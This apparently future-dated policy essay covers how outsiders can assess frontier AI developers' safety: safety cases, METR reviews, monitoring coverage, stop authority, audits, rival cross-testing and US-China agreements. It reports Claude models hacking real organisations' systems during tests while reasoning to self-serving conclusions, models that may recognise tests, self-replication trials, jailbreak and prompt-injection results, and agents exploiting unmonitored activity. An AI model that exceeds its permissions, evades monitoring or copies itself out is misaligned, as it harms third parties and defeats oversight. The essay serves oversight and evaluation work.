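Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to argue that its installation is safe, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous. An AI developer would likewise write the argument for safety, and the assessor would judge it.

A safety case can fail badly, as it did for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. Engineers finished the fleet's safety case in 2005. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people who wrote the safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown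 for more than 30 years, so they treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. BAE Systems, which did much of the work, left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

A developer whose models have never caused a catastrophe could easily make the same assumption. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted operators to write shorter ones themselves, in plain language, and to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe.

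An assessor can check for the same problem by asking which decisions the safety case has changed. If it has never delayed a release, led to a new test or caused anyone to rewrite a safeguard, it is probably just a formality. The assessor should also pick a few important claims and trace each one to the raw data, since a long document can cite many tests that don't support its conclusion.

### METR's review of October 2026

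On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which reviews that section of the August report. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight", and they used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions.

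METR had received more access a year earlier for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic supplied an unredacted draft and an internal review, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. A reviewer with a single document can mainly check whether its argument is coherent, but questioning staff may also uncover a problem that nobody wrote down.

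Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

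Anthropic probably reached the right conclusion without adequate assurance that it was right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires a model to be severely misaligned without anyone knowing (a 5% chance), the model to be capable enough to cause a catastrophe (2%), and the safeguards to fail (50%). If these chances are independent, the risk is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.05%. If the next model has a 60% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises thirtyfold to 1.5%, even though the developer's alignment training and safeguards are no worse. If the safeguards failed only 5% of the time, the risk from the more capable model would be 0.15%.

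A finding of low risk that depends on a model's limited capabilities can go out of date quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A month later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Assessors should therefore state which capability limits their conclusion depends on, so that the developer knows when it needs a new assessment.

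### Tests that a model may recognise

Tests for dangerous behaviour are most useful if the developer decides beforehand what result would stop a release. Assessors should also run their own tests, because a developer may have trained its model, deliberately or not, to do well on familiar ones. Cotra (2026), who works with METR, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether good results on alignment benchmarks reflect anything more than such training.

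A small number of tests can miss rare behaviour. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The testers had given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester would have a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong in five runs. If a model misbehaved once in 1,000 runs, testers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

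Repeating a test doesn't help if the model recognises it as a test and behaves well for that reason. Assessors can't rule this out, but they can measure how good the testers are at finding hidden misalignment. One team secretly trains a model to misbehave in certain circumstances, and another team tries to find the fault. If the second team usually succeeds, a clean result on a real model is stronger evidence that it has no hidden misalignment.

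In an earlier example, a clean test lowered an observer's estimate of the chance of misalignment only from 20% to 19%, because a misaligned model would pass 90% of the time. Suppose exercises with planted faults show that a misaligned model would pass only 20% of the time, while a sound model still passes 95% of the time. A clean result then lowers the estimate from 20% to 5%. The drop would be smaller if planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, which seems likely and is a good reason not to rely on tests alone.

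### What monitoring misses

Monitoring can catch behaviour that tests miss, because it covers a model's real work. An assessor should ask what share of that work the monitors cover, how often they catch a planted violation, and how quickly someone responds. If a monitor covers 70% of the activity and catches 90% of the violations there, it catches about 63% of all violations when they are spread evenly. It would catch fewer if a misaligned agent learned which activity was unmonitored. *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (Claims Journal, October 2026) reported that outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

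When a safeguard acts matters as much as what it covers. Much of the monitoring Anthropic describes in its risk report reviews a model's actions after they have happened. That is enough if a model has deliberately done poor safety research, because researchers can repeat the work, but it is too late if the model has copied itself to a computer outside the company. Anthropic also uses controls that act immediately, including isolated computing environments, reviews of code changes and filters that block some actions. An assessor should list the actions that nobody could undo and check that an immediate control covers each one.

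### Who can stop a run or a release

Good tests and monitoring achieve little if the people who see the results can't stop a training run or release. The best evidence that they can is a record of having done so for safety reasons. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training after the incidents of summer 2026, according to Cotra, though the incidents were already public by then.

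OpenAI seems to have treated private warnings differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, some OpenAI staff recognised the danger but couldn't get the company to act.

Written commitments to stop also help an assessor, who can check the company's conduct against them. Anthropic has given up some of its commitments to stop. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that the company's revised safety policy abandons its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

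This reply has some merit, since a developer that stops alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead. But a company that decides case by case can always find a reason to go ahead, and once it has dropped its commitment, an assessor can't find that it broke it. An assessor should at least ask the company to record, before each major training run, what result would make it stop.

Checks before release can also come too late, because developers use their most capable models internally first. Anthropic's risk report includes a review before internal deployment, and an assessor should find out whether the reviewers can block a model or only comment on it.

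### How a developer corrects an incident

A developer that handles an incident well finds its cause, looks for similar cases and shows that the fix works. Anthropic handled its incidents in 2026 well in some respects and poorly in others. In July, it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a configuration error they had access to the real internet.

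Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found these cases by searching about 141,000 records of its models' work. The search missed some records of models with internet access. Staff found those records in August, while collecting material to share with METR, and discovered a fourth incident from January. Preparing for an outside review exposed the mistake before the reviewers had examined anything.

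Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The search was impressively wide, but a Claude model might overlook the kinds of misbehaviour that other Claude models engage in. An assessor could check a random sample of the records that the initial scan set aside. But even if a sample of 3,000 were clean, one in every thousand of those records could still contain bad behaviour, which would be more than 470,000 records. A better test would be to plant known incidents among the records and see whether the search finds them.

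The cause of an incident determines what the developer should correct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems. The models had reasoned their way to conclusions that suited them, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Yet Mowshowitz also recounts that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error and not as evidence of misaligned goals, a claim it later walked back. If the letter was right, Anthropic would mainly need to fix the test environment, but if the models were also too willing to do harm, the same behaviour could appear wherever else they have internet access.

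A company has an interest in the more comfortable explanation for an incident, so outsiders should investigate serious incidents as well. In July 2026 METR proposed how outside investigators could do this, including what questions they should answer, what access they might need and how they should share their findings.

### Ten questions and one score

An assessor could combine these checks into a score, as ICAO does for aviation oversight. Suppose the assessor asks ten yes/no questions about each of two developers, X and Y, and requires evidence for each "yes".

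| Question | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Has the developer explained how misalignment in its systems could cause a catastrophe? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Does it test new models before using them internally? | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Does it check whether its models recognise tests? | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Do enough qualified people study the results before each decision? | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Does its monitoring cover all use of its most capable models? | Yes | Yes |
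| 6. Have outsiders tried to evade that monitoring in the past year? | Yes | Yes |
| 7. Can staff report problems without damaging their careers? | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Can someone with no stake in a release stop it? | **No** | Yes |
| 9. Has it corrected the causes of past incidents on time? | Yes | Yes |
| 10. Does it publish its risk reports on time? | Yes | **No** |
| Score | 90% | 90% |

Both developers score 90%, but X is much more dangerous. Suppose each has a 90% chance of finding a catastrophic fault in a new model before release. When Y finds one, it holds the model back 95% of the time. At X nobody can insist on holding a model back, and the company does so only 20% of the time. If a model has such a fault, the chance that Y releases it is 10% + (90% × 5%), or 14.5%. For X it is 10% + (90% × 80%), or 82%. X does well on the other nine questions, but that mostly helps it find faults,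 and it will probably release a model even after finding one.

The assessor should report a failure on the eighth question separately and withhold approval until X corrects it, whatever the score. Giving the question more weight isn't enough, because even if it counted as three ordinary questions, X would still score 75%, which looks respectable. ICAO's "significant safety concern" designation serves a similar purpose. A few other questions, such as whether monitoring covers the most capable models, may also deserve this treatment, but the list has to stay short for the score to be useful.

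X could also turn its "no" into a "yes" by giving a safety officer the power to stop a release while making clear that the officer shouldn't use it. The assessor should therefore ask for a case in which the officer used the power against the chief executive's wishes. A new officer may not have one, and then nobody knows yet whether the officer can really use the power.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

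The largest American developers have promised to let outsiders check them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, note that the title uses Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino describes the four layers of checks that companies training and deploying the most capable models should set up:

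- *Internal controls* monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including its potential to help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also stop models from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
- *An internal team* checks that the controls work and that the company corrects any faults.
- *An independent external auditor or evaluator* assesses whether the controls work.
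- *An independent committee of the company's board* receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company corrects the faults they find.

This structure is sensible because each layer can catch failures in the ones beneath it, and a board committee can overrule a chief executive who ignores the auditors. It also has companies check alignment, which many earlier rules on dangerous capabilities left out.

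However, the accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, credited the companies with accepting responsibility for safety, whereas Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to Basu. The text leaves open the possibility of later laws.

The wording also lets the companies decide what counts as a working control and who counts as independent. A company could hire a friendly auditor for a week and truthfully say that it had an external audit. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and strict standards could remove some of this freedom.

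### Why audits may leave the race as fast as before

Even strict audits might not slow the companies down. Gan applies the model of three racing labs to the accord. In this model, full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. The race starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, they put half of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months. If one rule set the same capability share for all three to maximise their combined expected profits, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 6%.

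The labs race because each one loses a lot by waiting alone. In the model, a lab that delays by a month on its own reduces its expected payoff by 0.25% because the money arrives later, and by another 2.5% because a rival is more likely to win. Its delay also reduces the danger by only a third as much as a delay by all three labs would. A lab therefore waits only if a month's delay by everyone would reduce the danger by at least 8.3% on the model's scale. Under a rule that binds all three, waiting is worthwhile if the reduction is just 0.25%, because no lab loses its place.

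Audits under the accord change neither a lab's chance of winning nor its share of the danger, so Gan concludes that they won't slow the race. They could still make it safer by getting labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised its share of computing power for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Part of the benefit would be lost because labs would respond to the lower risk by raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%. With 25% for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

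One careful lab can't replace a common rule either. If one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about 27% of the one that the common rule would bring.

These figures depend on illustrative assumptions, including the 75%, and Gan's model doesn't represent how the audits work. A real auditor might find a fault that takes months to correct, and a board committee that insisted on correcting it would slow the company down. Tan's model suggests that inspections can also reduce mistaken distrust between rivals, which would weaken one reason to hurry. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so their rivals may never see the reassuring ones. A reduction from 75% to 53.6% would also be well worthwhile, even though the remaining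 risk would be intolerable.

The argument therefore supports keeping audits and adding something to them. If a model had to pass an audit before release, a company that cut corners on safety would have to wait to release it. This rule would not limit how fast companies train models, so it would not reduce the danger from models they use internally.

### Audit laws and levels of assurance

Illinois has gone further than the accord by making audits compulsory. Its law SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits begin only in 2028. A company could replace its most capable model several times before the first audit and again between later ones, so the audits should examine how the company manages each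 new model, not only its current one.

A legal duty to have an audit doesn't determine how thorough the audit is. To address this, AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on AI auditing, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in January 2026. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. Higher levels require progressively more access and evidence. At the highest, auditors verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

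Such levels separate the estimated size of a risk from how much reason there is to believe the estimate. Without them, "low risk" could be the conclusion of a reviewer who read one document or of one who spent a year inside the company. Jurkovic and colleagues made this distinction in words when they agreed that the risk was low but found the assurance inadequate. A stated level would make it harder for a company to quote only the conclusion that the risk is low.

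Higher levels need more staff, more time and more access to secrets, so requiring the highest one for every model would be wasteful. A company that sells a modest chatbot might need only the lowest. The level should rise with a model's capabilities. When limited capability no longer keeps the risk low, the case for a model's safety has to depend on the developer's safeguards and alignment training, which are harder to verify. Rival companies may want a higher level than the public does because they have more reason to suspect deception, and they can also test each other's models.

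### Assessors who need the developer's permission

An assessor that depends on a developer for access may hesitate to criticise it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't restrain Anthropic because METR has too few staff, isn't really independent, and could lose any authority it has if Anthropic chose to take it away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable personal ties would usually have to give up an audit.

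METR's published work is some evidence that it isn't too friendly to Anthropic. METR found Anthropic's February argument inadequate, and it criticised the August report while Anthropic still had a veto. But this evidence can't fully answer Gyges, because outsiders don't know what an assessor with no social ties would have written. METR's conduct so far is also little evidence of whether it could continue if Anthropic withdrew its access.

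The terms improved in one respect in October 2026, when Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and a place to work. *Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-like access*, by the Japanese journalist Akinai (2026), reports that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish about risk. Amodei had promised such access in September and compared it to the access of government supervisors who work inside banks. But Anthropic can dismiss the METR staff, which a bank can't do to its supervisors.

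Even without the veto, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and readers worried about misalignment have their own reasons not to want a faster race, but they have to take METR's word for much of what it concluded.

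METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check the hidden evidence, but they can tell which conclusions to treat more cautiously. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, similarly stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it identified.

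A law could do more by giving assessors a right of access that the developer can't withdraw. It could also have a public body choose the assessor and pay the assessor from a fee on all developers, much as ICAO paid for its first audits from its regular budget. A government inspector could then see the redacted evidence and confirm that it supports the published conclusion, without revealing it to the company's rivals. The social ties would remain, because few people understand these systems well enough to assess them, and many of those people have worked together. Barring assessors from companies where they have close friends would reduce the problem but make qualified assessors even harder to find.

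### Assessing a developer without an agreed standard

Aviation auditors had ICAO's safety standards to audit against, but no equivalent standards exist for AI misalignment. Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is therefore premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a capable system would try to escape human control, and developers' safety claims are often too vague to prove or disprove. An auditor can then only accept the company's claims or rely on personal opinion.

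Cotra suggests that outsiders investigate first and audit later. They should form hypotheses about how a system might be dangerous, look for evidence in many ways, and publish as much of it as they can. Developers would then learn enough about each other's methods to try them. Scientists outside AI companies, who gain less from moving fast than the companies' employees do, could also help set standards. Publication would help with the problem of independence too, because readers could use the evidence to judge whether the assessor was competent or too lenient.

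This seems right for the hardest questions, such as how likely a model is to be misaligned. No checklist can settle them today, and a premature standard might lead developers to optimise for the wrong tests. It is less convincing for the simpler questions in the ten-question example, because an assessor doesn't need a mature science to find out whether monitoring covers a company's most capable model, whether anyone can stop a release, or whether the company has corrected the cause of its last incident.

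Assessors could start with these simpler questions while researchers work on the harder ones. The signatories of the White House Accord could agree on a first set of questions at one of their regular meetings and replace questions as the evidence improves. They should expect to do this often, because if every developer passes a question year after year, either the problem has gone away or the developers have learned how to pass without solving it.

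## Checks between rival companies and between the United States and China

Many of the people best able to test an AI developer's models work for its competitors. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and published the results in August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Customers could already use all six, but each company turned off some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests.

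Each company found faults in the other's models. In Anthropic's simulations, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely than Claude to help with dangerous requests, including some about drug synthesis and terrorist attacks, though o3 behaved at least as well as Claude overall. OpenAI found that the Claude models were easier than o3 and o4-mini to "jailbreak", meaning to prompt in ways that bypass their safety training. In a test designed to make models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but got more answers wrong.

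A rival's tests are useful because they have different blind spots. If each company's tests find 70% of faults and their misses are unrelated, the two sets together find 91%. The real gain is smaller, since the two sets probably share some blind spots. The companies also tested finished products, which reveal little about who studies the test results at the other company, how it monitors its internal agents or who can stop a release.

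### A deal that reached the lawyers

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies discussed a legally binding version in 2026. A summary by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the main terms. Each company would have tested the other's models for flaws and dangers through the API, the interface that customers' software uses. The draft covered only models already on sale, and each company promised not to keep the other's data.

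Under these terms, a dangerous model could have done harm during internal use, before the rival could test it. The deal would still have been worth having, for example because a contract could let the rival attack a model in ways that the usual terms of service forbid.

The companies dropped the deal at the contract stage, and nobody has publicly explained why. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an investor column with no inside account, suggests two obstacles. One is distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, since any tester collects such answers. Limiting the number of queries would help only partly, because a thorough safety test could easily need tens of thousands, and distillation may not need far more. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from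 Claude through fake accounts, but it attributed only about 150,000 of them to DeepSeek.

The other obstacle is liability. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said a company's liability would be "enormous" if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep it out of the scheme, but it also makes a rival's warning hard to ignore. Ehsan thinks a rule that binds every company would solve the problem, because no company would be alone in creating a written record of its faults. The column also warns that two dominant companies could certify each other, which would keep out smaller competitors without making anyone much safer.

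OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

### Testing a rival's models without permission

Governments can test a foreign company's public models without an agreement. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so CAISI ran the models on its own servers and compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks.

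When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also hid malicious instructions in the material given to AI agents. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to obey them as agents built on American frontier models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as evidence that "American AI dominates". Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, accused CAISI of demonising DeepSeek by treating ordinary weaknesses as a security threat. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's claims. This may matter to a government, but it has little to do with whether DeepSeek can control its systems.

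A more technical complaint is that CAISI tested DeepSeek's weights without the company's filter, whereas people can reach most of the leading American models only through services that may have filters of their own. In a paper in *Nature* that same month, DeepSeek rated R1 as moderately safe by itself and safer behind the filter, so this difference could account for some of the gap. But people who download the weights don't get the filter either, so CAISI's test was fair for that use.

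Chinese institutes also test American models. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two models the tools to copy themselves and told them to do it. Meta's Llama model produced a working copy in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen model did so in 90%. The researchers concluded that AI had crossed a "red line", but the test environment had no barriers to copying, so the result is weak evidence about whether either model could escape from a well-guarded computer. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Lab tested Chinese and American models for seven kinds of risk, including deception and self-replication. It found that some had passed its early-warning thresholds but none had crossed its red lines. The lab builds models itself, so it has an interest in the results, as CAISI's parent department does. The Fudan result did not favor the Chinese model, which copied itself more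 often than the American one.

The United States learns more this way than China does. American testers can retrain a Chinese model whose weights are public and study its internals. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret and don't offer those models in mainland China, so a Chinese institute has to use weaker American models or get around the restrictions.

Neither side can learn much about the other's internal practices from a released model. A model that is easy to jailbreak might come from a developer that never tested for this, one that tested but couldn't fix it, or one that thought refusals were pointless because users can remove them from open-weight models. Each would need a quite different remedy. Both sides can learn a little more by testing successive releases. If outsiders publish a fault and it is still there three releases later, the developer probably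 hasn't tried very hard to correct it. Correcting known faults is one of the five parts of competence, and it may be the only one that a rival can observe without inside access.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump and President Xi met three times between May and November 2026. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that they discussed an official AI dialogue at the first meeting, in Beijing, but did not set one up. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called this round the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

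At the Washington summit later that week, the United States and China agreed to hold a further dialogue in November and open a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

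By mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or how the other side should respond, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Earlier channels give some reason to doubt the new one. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the new channel has the advantage of requiring the two sides only to admit that both are vulnerable, not to trust each other first.

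On 10 November Bessent described a more ambitious agenda. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list this subject. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), Bessent's plan included no commitment to slow development.

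Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced a more specific agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no AI should start a major military operation on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not report him mentioning testing methods, which he had put on the agenda ten days earlier. Neither side has explained how the military pledge will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

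### How much of this concerns competence

The military pledge is about intent, because a government keeps it by choosing to leave people in charge, although it would need competent engineers to ensure that they are. "Minimum guardrails" could mean many things. Only the exchange of testing practices would directly address whether each side can find a dangerous fault, and so far it is only something the United States expects.

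The incident channel might reveal something about competence, because a government can report only the incidents its developers notice. But the number of alerts would be hard to interpret. Suppose two countries each have 20 serious incidents in a year.

| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 20 | 20 |
| Noticed by developers | 18 | 10 |
| Reported to the rival | 9 | 9 |

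Suppose one country is good at finding faults but secretive about them, while another is candid but misses half of its faults. If their rival receives nine alerts from each, the two look the same to it. So would a third country that had only nine incidents and reported them all.

The channel would be more informative if each alert gave the date the incident began and the date someone noticed it. For the Anthropic incident of January 2026, which staff discovered in August, the gap was about seven months. A government whose developers' gaps shrank from months to days would be showing real improvement, and the two dates would reveal almost nothing about how a model works. The government could lie about the dates, but it would already have chosen to report the incident.

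Lim and Kok point out that the channel also lacks a role for companies. Developers will usually know about an incident before their government does, and a company that expects punishment or bad publicity may not report it. An alert system between governments therefore depends on how well incidents are reported within each country.

### Certifying countries rather than companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a much stronger arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international body would check whether each country regulates its AI developers to an agreed minimum standard, as ICAO checks whether each country oversees its airlines. It would certify countries, and national regulators would remain responsible for the companies. Certified countries would refuse imports of products that use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries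 specialised chips. The scheme would not cover military AI.

Auditing regulators appeals to rivals mainly because foreign auditors would not have to enter a developer's offices. A Chinese auditor would examine the American regulator's powers, staff and records without needing to see an OpenAI model, but would therefore learn less about whether OpenAI is careful.

AI has no equivalent of ICAO's safety standards, but much of what ICAO asks of governments doesn't depend on them. An auditor can check whether the law gives a regulator power to stop a dangerous model, whether the regulator has money and qualified people, and whether it makes companies correct faults. The United States would struggle with the first of these because its federal scheme for examining new models before release is voluntary. China would do better, since it has required many public AI services to pass a security assessment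 and register before launch since 2023. But those checks mostly concern forbidden content. A 2024 technical standard calls for a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, which a badly misaligned model could easily do.

Accident data would also be missing, but this matters less than it seems, because even aviation has too few crashes to test most countries' audit scores. Crashes did create political pressure for audits. The AI incidents of 2026 have created some similar pressure, but so far it has led only to a voluntary domestic accord and an international hotline.

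Time is a much bigger difference. Costa Rica needed at least 20 months to regain its American rating, and in that time a leading AI developer could replace its best model several times. An AI certificate would have to lapse unless the country kept renewing it. Aviation does offer a useful compromise, because a downgraded country's airlines keep their existing routes. A country that lost its AI certificate could likewise keep exporting its existing models, but not new ones until it was recertified. That wouldn't help if the danger came from a model the developer used only internally.

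ICAO can borrow experienced inspectors from governments, but the people who best understand frontier AI mostly work for a few companies, which can pay far more than a regulator. Auditing a regulator takes less technical skill than auditing a model, but the auditors still have to judge whether the regulator's staff understand the tests they read. An AI regulator would probably depend on its companies even more than the FAA depended on Boeing.

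The penalty of losing access to a large market is the hardest part to copy. Much of the AI trade between the United States and China that a certificate could allow is already blocked for other reasons. American companies withhold their best models from China, and the US government tightened its limits on AI chips again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese developers therefore have little American access left to lose, as was the case for Russia's airlines in 2022.

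Trager and colleagues' wider ban, on goods that use AI anywhere in their supply chains, would hurt the country it targeted. The United States imported about $440 billion of goods from China in 2024, and factories now use AI somewhere in making a large share of their products. But the ban would also badly damage the country that imposed it, so a rival might not believe the threat. Washington could instead offer to relax its chip controls in return for certification. That looks unlikely, because Bessent told CNBC that keeping the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

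The scheme also lacks a state willing to do what the United States did in aviation. Kratsios rejects any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern the technology at all, Stan reports. The European Union could more plausibly take the lead, since its AI Act already binds foreign companies that sell there. A European certificate might influence middle-sized countries that want to attract AI developers, and could stop a careless company from escaping regulation by moving. It would do less to change how the United States and China treat each other.

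### Proving safety without revealing capability

Even a willing rival may hesitate to prove that its safety work is good, because the proof can contain secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2020) describe the general problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is keeping an agreement, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage. For some weapons, no level of monitoring meets both conditions, so the states make no agreement even if both want one.

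Former American officials have been open about this second use of transparency. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that they value safety talks partly for the insight the talks give into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese negotiators who read that have a good reason to disclose less.

How much a developer gives away depends on what it shows.

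| Evidence of competence | What a rival could also learn | A narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | What the best model can do | Whether it stayed below an agreed limit |
| How monitoring works | How to evade it | How many planted violations it caught |
| Decisions to hold back a model | What the developer is about to release | The same records a year later |
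| Who can stop a release, and how | Very little | None needed |

The last row is encouraging, because authority to stop is among the most important things to check and the easiest to disclose. The first row is harder, because a rival can learn even from a bare "above the limit" that a certain ability is possible, and may be encouraged to pursue it. The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that learning a competitor is close can also make a developer take fewer precautions.

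A technical method could keep both the model and the test secret. The tester loads its questions and the developer loads its model into a locked area of a chip that neither can look inside, and only the score comes out. In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tried this on a small scale with Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute, using the old model GPT-2 as a stand-in. Rivals would still have to trust whoever made the chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in chips designed for the Chinese market. Pakistani officials had similar worries about hidden switches in American nuclear locks. And because only the score comes out, nobody could read the model's answers and notice odd behaviour that the tester didn't foresee.

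### What inspectors can verify

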